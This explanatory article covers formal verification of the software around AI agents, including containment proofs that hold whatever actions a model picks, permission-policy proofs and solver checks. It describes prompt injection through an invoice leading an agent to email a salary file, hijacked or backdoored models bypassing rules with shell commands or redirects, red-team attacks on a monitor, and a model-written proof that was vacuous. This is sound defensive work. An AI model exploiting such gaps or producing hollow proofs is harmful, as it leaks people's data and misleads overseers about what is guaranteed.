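# What partial formal verification of AI agent systems achieves

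## What does it mean to verify only part of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical job in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes to the disk in a series of tool calls.

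Formal verification means giving a computer-checked proof that a program or design satisfies a precisely written property. Engineers have done this for compilers and operating system kernels. An AI agent is harder to verify because it is difficult to prove properties of the language model at its centre, though much of the ordinary software around the model can be verified. Partial verification means proving what one can and stating exactly what one assumes about the rest.

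Suppose a company's finance team uses an office agent that may read files only in `/work/reports`, call only the tools on a fixed list, and send email only to recipients on a second list. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that outsiders can hide instructions in the messages and web pages an agent reads, and so lead it into tool calls that look ordinary individually but do harm together. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden instruction to open the salary file and email it to a stranger. The company wants to know that this cannot happen, whatever the model has read.

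### A test and a proof

Verification needs a specification, a program, and an argument that the program meets the specification. The specification is the precise statement of what the component must do or must never do. For the office agent's folder rule, the program could be three lines of Python:

```python
def may_read(path):
    folder = "/work/reports"
    return path.startswith(folder)
```

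A programmer tries it on `/work/reports/march.txt` and gets True, then on `/home/ana/diary.txt` and gets False. Both answers are right, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would pass too.

A proof must cover every possible path. The specification is that for every path *p*, if `may_read(p)` returns True, then *p* lies inside `/work/reports`. If the function returns True, *p* begins with the thirteen characters of the folder's name, but it may still lie outside the folder because the fourteenth character could be anything. For example, `/work/reports-private/salaries.txt` begins with the same thirteen characters but belongs to a different folder. The proof fails at this step, which is also where the program is wrong. Adding a slash to the end of the folder's name fixes both the program and the proof. Every path the function accepts then starts with `/work/reports/`, so its first two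 folders are `work` and `reports`, however long the path is.

Programmers have made this mistake in released software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in a file tool for AI agents. The tool belongs to a reference collection for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It could give access to files outside the permitted folder if their path began with the same characters as the folder's path. The notice rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity.

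Several kinds of software help build such arguments. With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person (or, increasingly, an AI) writes the argument in a formal language and a small program checks every step. This can take a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. An automatic solver, such as Z3, takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. A verifier such as Dafny translates an annotated program into such formulas and passes them to the solver. A model checker explores the states a program can reach and, if one of them breaks the property, returns the steps that led there.

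Model checkers often follow a loop only up to a set number of rounds. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a model checker for the programming language Rust and test it on a short function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. No input needs more than 93 rounds of the loop, so following it for 94 would cover every input, but the checker had not finished after an hour. When they supplied an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, the check took 0.54 seconds. However, the guarantee they checked was only that the result is greater than zero. A more natural guarantee is that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not handle that automatically. Someone told only that the function was "verified" would probably guess wrong about which property had been checked.

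Donaldson stresses that no checker catches a mistake in the specification. A proof can also be vacuous, which means it succeeds only because nothing tests its property. For example, if a programmer writes an assumption that can never be true, the proof succeeds for any program. Delmas and colleagues advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as code.

### If the assumptions hold

Every formal verification result has the same form: if the assumptions hold, the property holds. The proof of the repaired `may_read` concerns the text of a path, while the company cares about the file that the computer opens. The path `/work/reports/../payroll/salaries.txt` passes the repaired check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the file is outside the reports folder. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can also lead outside the folder. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*,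 from the security company that found the prefix flaw, describes a second way out of the same file tool that uses such a link. The theorem therefore needs two assumptions. If no path contains double dots, and no link in the folder leads out of it, then every file that the function approves lies inside. Somebody still has to ensure that both assumptions hold.

Verifying only part of a system means proving that, for every *U* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the verified component *V* and *U* running together satisfy the property *P*, where *U* is everything around *V*. The result is more useful when *A* is weaker. For example, a proof that assumes nothing about the model's behaviour is more useful than one that assumes the model is well-behaved.

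The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts that it does not. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be right for the proof to hold in practice. It usually includes the specification itself. In *QED at Large*, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of a trusted base to computer security research from 1981 and list other parts of it: formal models of components (such as a processor), components that have no formal model (such as an operating system), and the tools that check the proof. Interface code, which some papers call a shim, is the unverified code that connects a verified component to the rest of the system. In the office agent, a few lines of interface code must extract the path from the model's request and pass it to `may_read`. If those lines check one path and open another, the agent could open a forbidden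 file even though the proof is still correct.

A component can lie outside the boundary without belonging to the trusted base. The compiler belongs to the trusted base because a faulty compiler could break a correct `may_read`. If `may_read` guards every read, the model can stay out of the trusted base, whatever files it requests. In many existing agents, though, the model is in the trusted base, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, because the designers rely on training to make it refuse. They point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%.

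We can exclude the model from the trusted base only if we also assume effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified component. If the office agent has an extra tool that runs arbitrary commands, it can open the salary file without `may_read` running.

The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel known for its formal proof, publish the assumptions behind that proof. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches, the hardware, and any device that writes to memory directly. For some processors, the list no longer includes the compiler, because an automatic tool now verifies the compiled program. An auditor with such a list can examine a few specific things instead of the whole kernel.

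### The layers of an agent

An action passes through many pieces of software between the model and the world. Suppose the office agent is about to email the March report to a colleague.

| Layer | Its part in sending the email |
|---|---|
| Model | Produces text that asks for the email |
| Output parser | Turns the text into a typed action: one drawn from a fixed list, with fixed kinds of arguments (here a recipient, a subject and a body) |
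| Agent framework | Passes the chosen action to the right tool and returns the result to the model |
| Policy engine | Checks the action against written rules and allows or refuses it |
| Tools | Fetch the report and hand the message to the mail server |
| Sandbox | Confines the running agent to certain files and network addresses |
| Operating system | Performs the actual reads and connections |
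| Hardware | Executes the instructions |

Researchers and companies have proved properties of several of these layers, though not for the same agent. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework. They did not verify the output parser, and assumed it delivers well-formed typed actions. Parsers can be verified, though, and Ringer and colleagues cite a verified parser written in a proof assistant.

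Verifying a policy engine involves proving properties of both the engine and its rules. Donaldson mentions that Amazon Web Services has a formally verified engine for deciding authorization requests. But an engine can correctly apply a bad rule. *Tether* (2026) therefore uses Lean to prove that a written policy preserves chosen conditions over action sequences of any length, for instance that secret data never enters the agent's context. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a lighter check. It generates rules from plain-language instructions and automatically screens them for contradictions and vacuous rules.

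Work on tools is more recent. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) covers skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The method analyzes each script without running it, computes an upper limit on its possible effects, and compares that limit with what the skill declares. Metere does not try to verify the model and treats it as an adversary.

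The software and hardware beneath an agent are verified unevenly. Amazon's developers run Kani's proofs on every code change to Firecracker, the software that isolates customers' workloads on two of its cloud services, but each proof covers a particular function and depends on how well its author described the inputs. The proofs of the seL4 kernel reach from a high-level specification down to the binary code. The usual host for an agent lacks such proofs. Moon and Varshney class the sandbox, kernel and hardware beneath their framework as audited, not verified, and cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let attackers gain privileges. Chip designers use proof tools before they approve a design, but Donaldson and his collaborators found errors in major commercial tools, including cases where the tool could "prove" a false result. Proofs about a design also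 don't prevent cosmic rays from flipping bits in memory.

An office agent built from PocketFlow, Firecracker and Linux would thus have a proved central loop and a sandbox with some proved functions, both running on an unproved kernel. To combine those proofs, someone would have to show that each one establishes what the next one assumes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

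### Why the model stays outside

The obvious reason to verify only part of an agent is the number of possible inputs to its model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case.

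Specialised tools do better by looking inside the network and reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once, but they are still far from handling language models. The largest network in the field's annual contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The contest also included two image classifiers that were transformers, the design behind language models, but their proposers had shrunk them to two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, argues that even a "very small" model of a few billion parameters is wildly beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

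Better tools may push that limit back, but the lack of a specification is harder to fix. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that work on learned models has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, mainly local robustness. A model is locally robust if a small change to the input does not change its answer. This is easy to write as a formula, such as one requiring that the label stay the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255. Nobody has a formula for whether a summary of a report is accurate, or for whether an instruction came from a colleague or from a stranger who hid it in an invoice. Researchers also disagree about whether proofs could ever cover an action's consequences in the physical world.

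Running a model, by contrast, has a clean specification, because the calculation of the next token from the weights and the preceding tokens is a well-defined mathematical function. Donaldson and his colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun a project, Keystone, to prove that heavily optimised serving software computes that function correctly. They are also concerned with failures of isolation between customers who share a processor. The office agent would benefit from this work, but its judgement would not improve. If the weights led it to request that the salary file be mailed to a stranger, the software would compute that request correctly.

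## Can the software around a model be proved safe without trusting the model?

If a model's output could cause the salary file to be sent to a stranger, something outside the model has to block it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) observe in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* that designers mostly place controls inside the agent's own runtime, for instance in system prompts. A system prompt works only if the model follows it. A person could approve each action instead. Anthropic tried this in its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Anthropic also uses sandboxes and virtual machines to limit what an agent can do.

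Moon and Varshney introduced containment verification in May 2026. They prove that an agent framework enforces a written policy whatever actions the model chooses. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training, goals or intelligence, but it makes several assumptions about the software.

### Treating the model as an arbitrary choice

An agent framework runs a loop. In a much simplified form, it looks like this:

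```python
while steps < max_steps:
    action = any_action()      # stands for the model
    if allowed(action):
        perform(action)
    steps = steps + 1
```

To prove something about this loop, a verifier has to account for every value that `any_action()` could return. Researchers call such a procedure a havoc oracle, after the havoc command in some verification languages, which gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type. The oracle can return any typed action, such as a request to read any path, but nothing else.

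The oracle can produce any possible sequence of actions, including any that a real model would produce, even one that an attacker has hijacked. A property that holds for the oracle therefore holds for every model. The result is not a percentage, as it would be for a filter that catches 99% of attacks.

This approach limits what can be proved, because the proof can't assume that the model behaves well. For example, it can't show that the office agent will finish its summary, since the oracle might request the same forbidden file until the steps run out. Moon and Varshney limit the method to "boundary-enforceable" properties, which can be stated in terms of typed actions, their arguments, the events that reach the outside world and the state of the system. These include "The agent opens no file outside the reports folder" but not "The summary is accurate."

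David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) also reached this form of guarantee in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, where they used Lean to check a theorem about agents that probe websites for security flaws. Their theorem also covers a model that is backdoored or only pretends to be aligned. According to Metere, treating the model as an adversary is the strongest position available to a method that does not look inside it.

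### From a simple machine to the real loop

Moon and Varshney model the framework at two levels. An abstract model tracks little more than what the policy mentions, such as the paths read so far, the tools called and the number of steps taken. An operational model follows the framework's dispatch loop, the code that receives each action and decides what runs next.

Both are transition systems, meaning each has a set of starting states and a rule for which steps are possible. In one step, a system in state *s* receives an action *a*, emits an event *e*, such as a file read, and moves to a state *s′*. When the loop refuses an action, it emits a "stutter", an event with no outside effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true or false of each step.

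Proving the policy for the abstract model is the easier job. Dafny checks that the starting states are safe and that any single step from a safe state, under any action, obeys the policy and leads to another safe state. The harder job is to show that the operational model never does anything that the abstract model could not also do, which computer scientists call refinement. The proof uses a relation *R* that pairs operational states with abstract states, and a relation *Q* that pairs their events. It has to establish three conditions:

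- Every starting state of the operational model has a partner among the abstract starting states.
- Suppose two states are partners and the operational model takes a step on action *a*. Then the abstract model can take a step on the same action, the two events are partners, and so are the two new states.
- If two steps correspond in this way and the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, then the operational step obeys the operational policy.

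By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and the three conditions hold, then every step of the operational model satisfies its own policy for every sequence of actions.

The argument is an induction on the number of steps. Any run of the operational model begins in a state that has an abstract partner. If the two models are still partners after *i* steps and the AI model chooses an action, the operational model takes a step, and the abstract model can copy it using the same action. They are then partners after *i* + 1 steps. The whole run therefore has an abstract copy driven by exactly the same actions. The abstract model is safe for all sequences of actions, so it is safe for this one, regardless of why the AI model chose those actions. The last condition carries that result back to the operational model, step by step.

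Suppose the office agent's seventh action is to request to read `/work/payroll/salaries.txt`. A correct loop refuses and stutters, and the abstract model stutters too. If a bug made the loop read the file, no abstract step would match, because none reads a file outside the folder. The second condition would fail, and Dafny would reject the proof before anyone ran the agent.

The induction also needs an invariant about the loop's bookkeeping. In this case, part of the invariant is that the step count never exceeds its limit and that the recorded history has the length the step count requires.

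### The PocketFlow proof

Pocket Flow's documentation describes a framework of 100 lines in which developers connect small tasks, called nodes, by labelled actions. The framework has no built-in tools or model wrappers, so developers write their own. Leaving these out makes the framework's loop convenient to verify, but a proof of the loop would not cover much of a working agent's code.

Moon and Varshney verified the loop for an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules. The loop may read a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace root, call only the tools on a list, and take another step only while the step count is below a limit. The office agent's folder and tool rules fit this policy. Its rule about email recipients does not, so someone would have to add that rule and prove that the loop follows it.

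The folder rule also shows why one has to read a proved property closely. In the machine-checked lemma, the condition on each path is `StartsWith(path, root)`, in simplified notation. If this compares text, as its name suggests, the specification contains the same mistake as `may_read`. The theorem would be true, but the salary file in `/work/reports-private` would still be readable. Whoever deploys the loop should make the same repairs as for `may_read`, unless other code already does.

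Language models wrote most of the formal material. A seven-phase pipeline used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, the operational model and the proof. A model that has seen the implementation may write a specification that merely describes it, and the implementation would then satisfy the specification even if it were unsafe. The pipeline therefore includes an "information barrier", which gives the step that writes the safety property the framework's interface and a template, but not the framework's code.

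Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final proof:

- Resolution requires the Dafny code to parse and pass type checking within thirty seconds.
- The vacuity check strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must reject the result. If Dafny still accepts it, the specification did not demand enough of the framework.
- For the discrimination check, a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too.

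Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two workflows, one in which an agent reads files and one in which an agent retrieves documents and uses them to answer questions. They ran each workflow once with the barrier and once without it. Every path through the workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny proved each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more tokens because the model also had to read the repository.

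Dafny then translated the verified loop into Python. When Moon and Varshney fed the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies to this translated loop, not to the ordinary PocketFlow package that developers install. The example is also small, and Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated dispatch code.

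### A rule with nothing to check

One of the four runs produced a valid but useless proof. In the document retrieval workflow, a node checks a document against a list of permitted documents and then adds its identifier to the `docs_read` list. The template for the safety property had lists of tool calls and permitted tools but no field for documents.

With the barrier in place, the language model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the tool rule came to mean that the agent read only permitted documents. The names were misleading, but the rule did restrict the agent.

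Without the barrier, the language model could see that `docs_read` was a separate field with no counterpart in the template. It wrote a specification in which the list of tool calls never changed. The safety condition was, in effect:

> For every position *j* in `tool_calls`, the tool at *j* is in `allowed_tools`.

The list stayed empty, so there was no position to check and the condition was automatically true. The rule would still have been true if the agent had read every document in the company.

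All three checks passed. The vacuity and discrimination checks damage the part of the proof about the loop's bookkeeping, and that part was sound, so Dafny rejected the damaged versions. Neither check tests whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose another check, which would require every rule to have a reachable state where the list it governs is not empty, but they had not added it to the pipeline.

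This run shows that a general test for vacuity can miss a vacuous rule in an otherwise meaningful proof, though a single run cannot show how common this failure is. The evidence for the information barrier is also mixed. The barrier was meant to prevent specifications that merely describe the code, but the runs without it produced none. It instead prevented the vacuous-rule failure. Moon and Varshney argue that the barrier blocks all information about the implementation by construction, but their mathematical statement of this is conditional on the language model's weights, which may already contain knowledge of PocketFlow's code because it has been public since 2024.

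### Effects that bypass the loop

The theorem concerns events in a mathematical model. Applying it to a running agent also requires assuming effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. Moon and Varshney list several things that would violate this assumption, including direct Python calls, calls into code written in other languages, and file or network access that the surrounding process has.

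The trusted base they list consists of effect exclusivity, the policy, the relations that connect the abstract and operational models, the code that turns the AI model's raw output into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. It does not include the AI model, its prompts or its training.

Developers can easily write a rule that accidentally omits some of the tools it should cover. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) presents a system that checks each tool call against rules before the call takes effect. In one of its experiments, three tools for placing records produced an effect that a spatial rule should have restricted. Their calls bypassed the rule without any clever attack on the checker, because the rule didn't cover those tools.

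Web requests raise a similar problem. In an example from David and colleagues, an agent may contact only the subdomains of `example.com`. It requests a permitted page, and the server redirects it to another company's domain. Their monitor treats the redirected request as a new event and blocks it. But many web libraries can follow redirects automatically. If the library does this and the monitor checks only the address the agent first supplied, the second request never reaches the monitor.

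Moving the monitor closer to the hardware solves only part of this. A monitor in the operating system kernel can detect network connections that a check on tool calls might miss. However, web traffic is usually encrypted before it reaches the kernel, so a monitor there cannot distinguish a request to read a page from a request to submit a form. David and colleagues therefore require rules about web methods to be enforced before encryption, such as in a tool wrapper or a proxy. A deployment may need monitors in both places, and an argument that together they cover every route.

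Another way to support effect exclusivity is to limit which components hold credentials. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a paper from the company AlphaBitCore, separates the component that plans from the component that carries out effects, and gives only the second the credentials to change anything. In the office agent, only the code behind the verified loop would have the mail server's password. A hijacked model could still output any request to send an email, but an attempt to send one by connecting directly to the mail server would fail. This doesn't help with resources that need no credentials, such as files that every process on the machine can read.

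Rhodes and Kang allow for imperfect separation. Their theorem limits an attacker's chance of success to a sum that includes the chance of breaking the cryptography and the chance that an effect escapes the record. No proof makes the second chance small, because it depends on how carefully people manage credentials and install the software. Estimating how likely effect exclusivity is to fail is more realistic than listing it as an assumption.

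### Short lists and shell commands

Suppose the office agent has only three actions: `read_report(name)`, `search_mail(query)` and `send_email(recipient, subject, body)`, where the recipient must be one of ten colleagues. If effect exclusivity holds and the tools do what their names suggest, an attacker who fully controls the model can still read reports, search the mailbox and send unwelcome emails to those ten people. That could do real damage, but the company can list in advance what the attacker could do. None of the actions opens the payroll folder, so the model cannot request access to it.

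Now a developer adds `run_shell(command)` so that the agent can convert a spreadsheet. The command is ordinary text, and the model sends this:

```sh
cat /work/payroll/salaries.txt
```

The verified loop handles this as a call to `run_shell`, which is on the list of permitted tools, so the tool rule holds. The folder rule doesn't apply because the call isn't a read action. Every statement in the theorem is still true, but the theorem now guarantees only that the agent uses listed tools, one of which can run any program, and that the loop eventually stops. The step limit is also weaker, because one command can start a program that keeps running after the loop ends. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever limits the shell itself has.

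Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show why no general method lets the loop inspect each command and perfectly refuse the dangerous ones. They imagine an agent with two approved tools, a program *p* and an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. The agent first runs *p* on some input. If *p* finishes, the agent passes a dangerous program *q* to the interpreter as data. The agent requests only approved tools on every input, but *q* runs exactly when *p* finishes, and for some choices of *p* no algorithm can predict this for every input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

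Real computers have finite memory and stop programs that take too long. Franco and Gershenson show that under such limits a computer can in principle answer the question by simulating the agent, but the problem is still intractable in general.

Their title is broader than this argument supports. The results rule out a guard that blocks every program equivalent to a dangerous one and allows all others, but not a guard that also blocks many harmless programs, such as one that allows only a short list of actions. That guard blocks both the theft of the salary file and the conversion of the spreadsheet. It doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, because it checks each action as it arrives. David and colleagues proved that, for their own policies, a computer can always decide whether the next action is permissible.

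A strong guarantee therefore makes the agent less useful. In this example the agent loses little, because the developer could replace the shell with an action `convert_spreadsheet(name)`. A programming agent has to run code that nobody has seen before, so there may be no such substitute. The developer can put the shell in a sandbox that contains only the reports folder and has no network access, but then the sandbox provides the protection, not the proof about the loop. Metere expects most of an agent's skills to be tested but not formally verified, with verification reserved for the few that can do serious harm, such as those that make payments or start new processes.

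### Does the guarantee weaken as models improve?

According to a notice for a talk on containment verification, the proof applies whether the system is narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned or adversarial. This is true of the verified loop, because the theorem covers every sequence of typed actions, including the most harmful one, and a more intelligent model cannot choose a sequence outside that set.

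In the abstract that the ICML conference lists, Moon and Varshney also say that the framework enforces the policy for every possible output of the AI. That is broader than the theorem, which applies only once the unverified parser has produced a typed action. The same limit affects other parts of the agent:

| Part of the agent | What a more capable model could do |
|---|---|
| Verified loop | Nothing that the proof does not already cover |
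| Output parser and interface code | Find text that the code handles wrongly |
| Policy | Find harmful plans made entirely of permitted actions |
| Tools | Find arguments that trigger a bug in a permitted tool |
| Sandbox, operating system and hardware | Find an unknown flaw and use it to bypass the loop |
| People who read the output | Persuade someone to do what the agent cannot |

Moon and Varshney reply that the remaining question is whether the specification matches the running software, and that the answer does not depend on the model. Engineers can also inspect and repair a mismatch. Moon and Varshney contrast this with methods that rely on a model's good behaviour, whose assumptions they expect to become harder to verify as models grow more capable.

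This is right about whether a gap exists, but not about whether an agent will exploit it. For violations of the written policy, one can separate the two:

P(violation) = P(a gap exists) × P(the model finds and uses it, if it exists)

The first factor, the chance that a gap exists, depends on the software. The second, the chance that the model finds and exploits the gap, rises with the model's ability. Some agents already have this ability, since David and colleagues study agents whose job is to find and exploit vulnerabilities. But the second factor can never exceed 1, so the chance of a violation can never exceed the chance that a gap exists. If careful reviewers put that chance at 5%, the chance of a violation is at most 5% for any model, however capable. A method that depends on the model's behaviour offers no comparable limit.

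The limit is only as reliable as the estimate, and an agent's past record can be a poor basis for that estimate. A year without a violation may mean that the software has no gap, or only that the model was not good enough to find one. If the company then installs a stronger model in the same verified framework, the theorem still holds, but the year of safe operation is much weaker evidence. Giving the stronger model more tools can also change the first factor, because each new tool is another place where a gap could be.

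## What does a proved permission policy guarantee?

Moon and Varshney prove that the loop follows the written rules, but they take the rules themselves as given. Other groups have tried to prove things about the rules. When someone then calls an agent's permission policy "verified", the word could refer to any of four claims:

- The engine evaluates the rules correctly.
- The rules satisfy a stated invariant, such as "no salary data leaves the company".
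- The rules express what the owner wants.
- The events and labels that the engine receives describe what really happened.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. In the office agent, a faulty engine might let an "allow" rule override a "deny" rule. With a perfect engine, the rules might still let the agent copy the salary file into an open folder and email the copy. Rules that prevent this might still list a colleague who left last month as an approved recipient. And if someone saved the salaries under another name without marking the file secret, a correct engine with good rules would let the agent email it.

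Proofs can establish the claims about the engine and the invariant. People mostly test or assume the claims about intent and events, because nobody has a formula for what the owner wants and an operating system does not report its activity in the terms the rules use.

### Can a secret file reach an outsider?

Suppose the company lets the office agent read `/work/payroll/salaries.txt` to total the payroll, and also lets it email customers. Can any allowed sequence of actions send salary data to someone outside the company?

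*Tether*, a monitor from Google DeepMind for agents that run shell commands, can answer such questions for sequences of any length. Adapted to the office agent, the condition to prove is:

> For every sequence of actions that policy Π allows from the starting state *S*<sub>0</sub>, every file *f* and every recipient *h*: if σ<sub>0</sub>(*f*) = Secret and *f* ⇝ *h*, then *h* ∈ Staff.

Here σ<sub>0</sub>(*f*) is the label of file *f* at the start, and *f* ⇝ *h* means that data from *f* reaches *h* at some point in the sequence. A single sequence that breaks the condition refutes it. Suppose the company's first policy has one rule, which looks at the file's path, and allows everything else:

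```
on email(file, recipient):
    allow if recipient in Staff or file not in /work/payroll
```

The counterexample takes two steps:

```
copy("/work/payroll/salaries.txt", "/work/reports/march.txt")
email("/work/reports/march.txt", "stranger@example.net")
```

No rule mentions copying, and the attached file is outside the payroll folder, so the policy allows both steps.

To prevent this, the monitor has to remember what happened earlier. *Tether* keeps a label for each file and another label, *T*, for the model's context, which is the material the model has read so far. In simplified form, with only the labels Public and Secret, actions change the labels as follows:

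| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| `read(f)` | *T* becomes Secret if *f* is Secret |
| `copy(f, g)` | *g* takes the label of *f* |
| `write(g)` | *g* becomes Secret if *T* is Secret |
| `email(f, h)` | None |

The company can now write a rule that allows an email to an outsider only if the attached file is Public. Copying the salaries into `march.txt` makes that file Secret, so the rule blocks the second step, although it would have allowed the same email before the copy. But the agent can still leak the salaries by reading the salary file and typing the figures into the body of an email that has no attachment, so the rule must also require *T* to be Public.

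With that addition, the condition can be proved by induction on the number of actions. The invariant is that every file containing data from a Secret file is itself Secret, and that *T* is Secret if the context contains such data. This holds at the start, when the context is empty. Reading, copying and writing each preserve it, as the table shows. An email to an outsider goes out only if the file and *T* are both Public, so by the invariant the email contains no data from a Secret file.

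*Tether* uses a language model to look for either a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks the result, so the model doesn't have to be trusted. The developers proved seven invariants of this kind for a policy with 24 rules. They also proved general properties of the engine, for instance that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's denial, and that a denied action leaves every label unchanged. The definition used in these proofs is also the program that evaluates the rules when the agent runs, so there is little room for what was proved to differ from what runs.

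### Working out what a command did

The proof is about `copy` and `email`, but an agent with a shell sends commands. It might copy a file with `cp`, a Python script or a chain of programs. *Tether* includes a second component, Isolate, that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Isolate translates the record into a list of abstract actions, and the Lean engine checks them. If the engine allows them all, Isolate makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

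System calls show that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file. Isolate treats the data as coming from the first file. This errs on the side of refusal, as long as Isolate detects every read and write.

No proof shows that Isolate labels data correctly, so its developers tested it. They generated workflows with known data flows, ran them using randomly chosen system mechanisms, and compared Isolate's labels with the correct ones. They also told a language model to attack the monitor. Its attacks on the earliest version succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Isolate missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The hard-link bug did not invalidate the proofs about the policy.

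On two benchmarks of programming and system administration tasks, *Tether* blocked all 344 attacks in which it could trace every action. The figure excludes attacks that used background processes or databases, and attacks that depend on what a permitted edit means.

### A language model back in the trusted base

*Tether* proposes covering attacks that depend on meaning, such as a back door written into a file the agent may edit, by adding trusted language-model classifiers that predict the abstract actions. The theorem's main assumption would then be that a language model describes every action correctly, even while reading text an attacker may have written. Moon and Varshney designed containment verification to avoid that kind of assumption.

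*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a tool called VeriGuard, which proves that its policy code meets a formal contract before deployment. When the agent runs, however, a language model translates the agent's data into the arguments that the code checks. If the model supplies the wrong recipient, the code can approve an email that should be blocked, even though it meets its contract.

*Tether* offers some evidence on how often such a model might err. A language model that reviews commands in Claude Code caught 315 of the same 344 attacks, and 307 when it also had the policy's text. It was making the whole decision rather than assigning labels, but a classifier with a similar error rate would make the theorem's assumption false in several of every hundred attacks.

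Designers can limit the damage by letting the classifier raise labels but not lower them. If raising a label never permits more actions, a mistaken classifier can block legitimate work or fail to add protection, but it can't permit an action that the policy forbids under the traced labels.

### Checking one action at a time

Many policies have no memory. Amazon's open-source language Cedar decides each request separately, using rules such as this one:

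```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"reports"
);
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Amazon's developers wrote a definition of the language in Lean and a faster engine in Rust. According to *Tether*, they compare the two by differential testing, giving both the same inputs and looking for different answers. Proofs about the Lean definition therefore apply to the Rust engine only as far as those tests support the match. Amazon has also used Lean to verify the analysis that translates questions about Cedar policies into formulas for a solver.

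NVIDIA uses a solver to review changes to an agent's permissions. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents the method for OpenShell, the company's sandbox for long-running agents. An operator sets a limit that no policy may exceed. When someone proposes a new policy, the solver looks for an action *a* such that

> New(*a*) and not Limit(*a*).

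If no such action exists, the new permissions stay within the limit. Otherwise, as NVIDIA explains, the prover returns a concrete action that exceeds the limit, which the reviewer can then judge. Suppose the office agent asks for permission to email every address ending in `example.com`, the company's domain, and the limit allows email only to the company's own addresses. The prover could return an email to `eve@notexample.com`, which ends in `example.com` but isn't a company address.

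OpenShell is adopting Cedar. One reason, according to Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026), is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine whether one policy permits more than another. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar solver-based tool for policies in the company's own expression language. It also warns that an AI agent may write a policy that passes every existing test but fails in production.

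These comparisons cover only single actions, so they would miss the leak through `march.txt`. Copying a file and emailing a file from the reports folder are each within the limit. A memoryless policy could prevent the leak by refusing all access to the payroll folder, but then the agent couldn't total the payroll.

Amazon's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about the history of tool calls. It records events but keeps no lasting labels on files. *Tether* argues that it can therefore follow data only through a fixed number of copies. For example, a rule that matches one copy followed by an email would miss data that was copied twice before being emailed. This assessment comes from the developers of a competing system, who did not run Dogwood on their benchmarks because its sandbox supports only a restricted shell.

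### Permissions that run out

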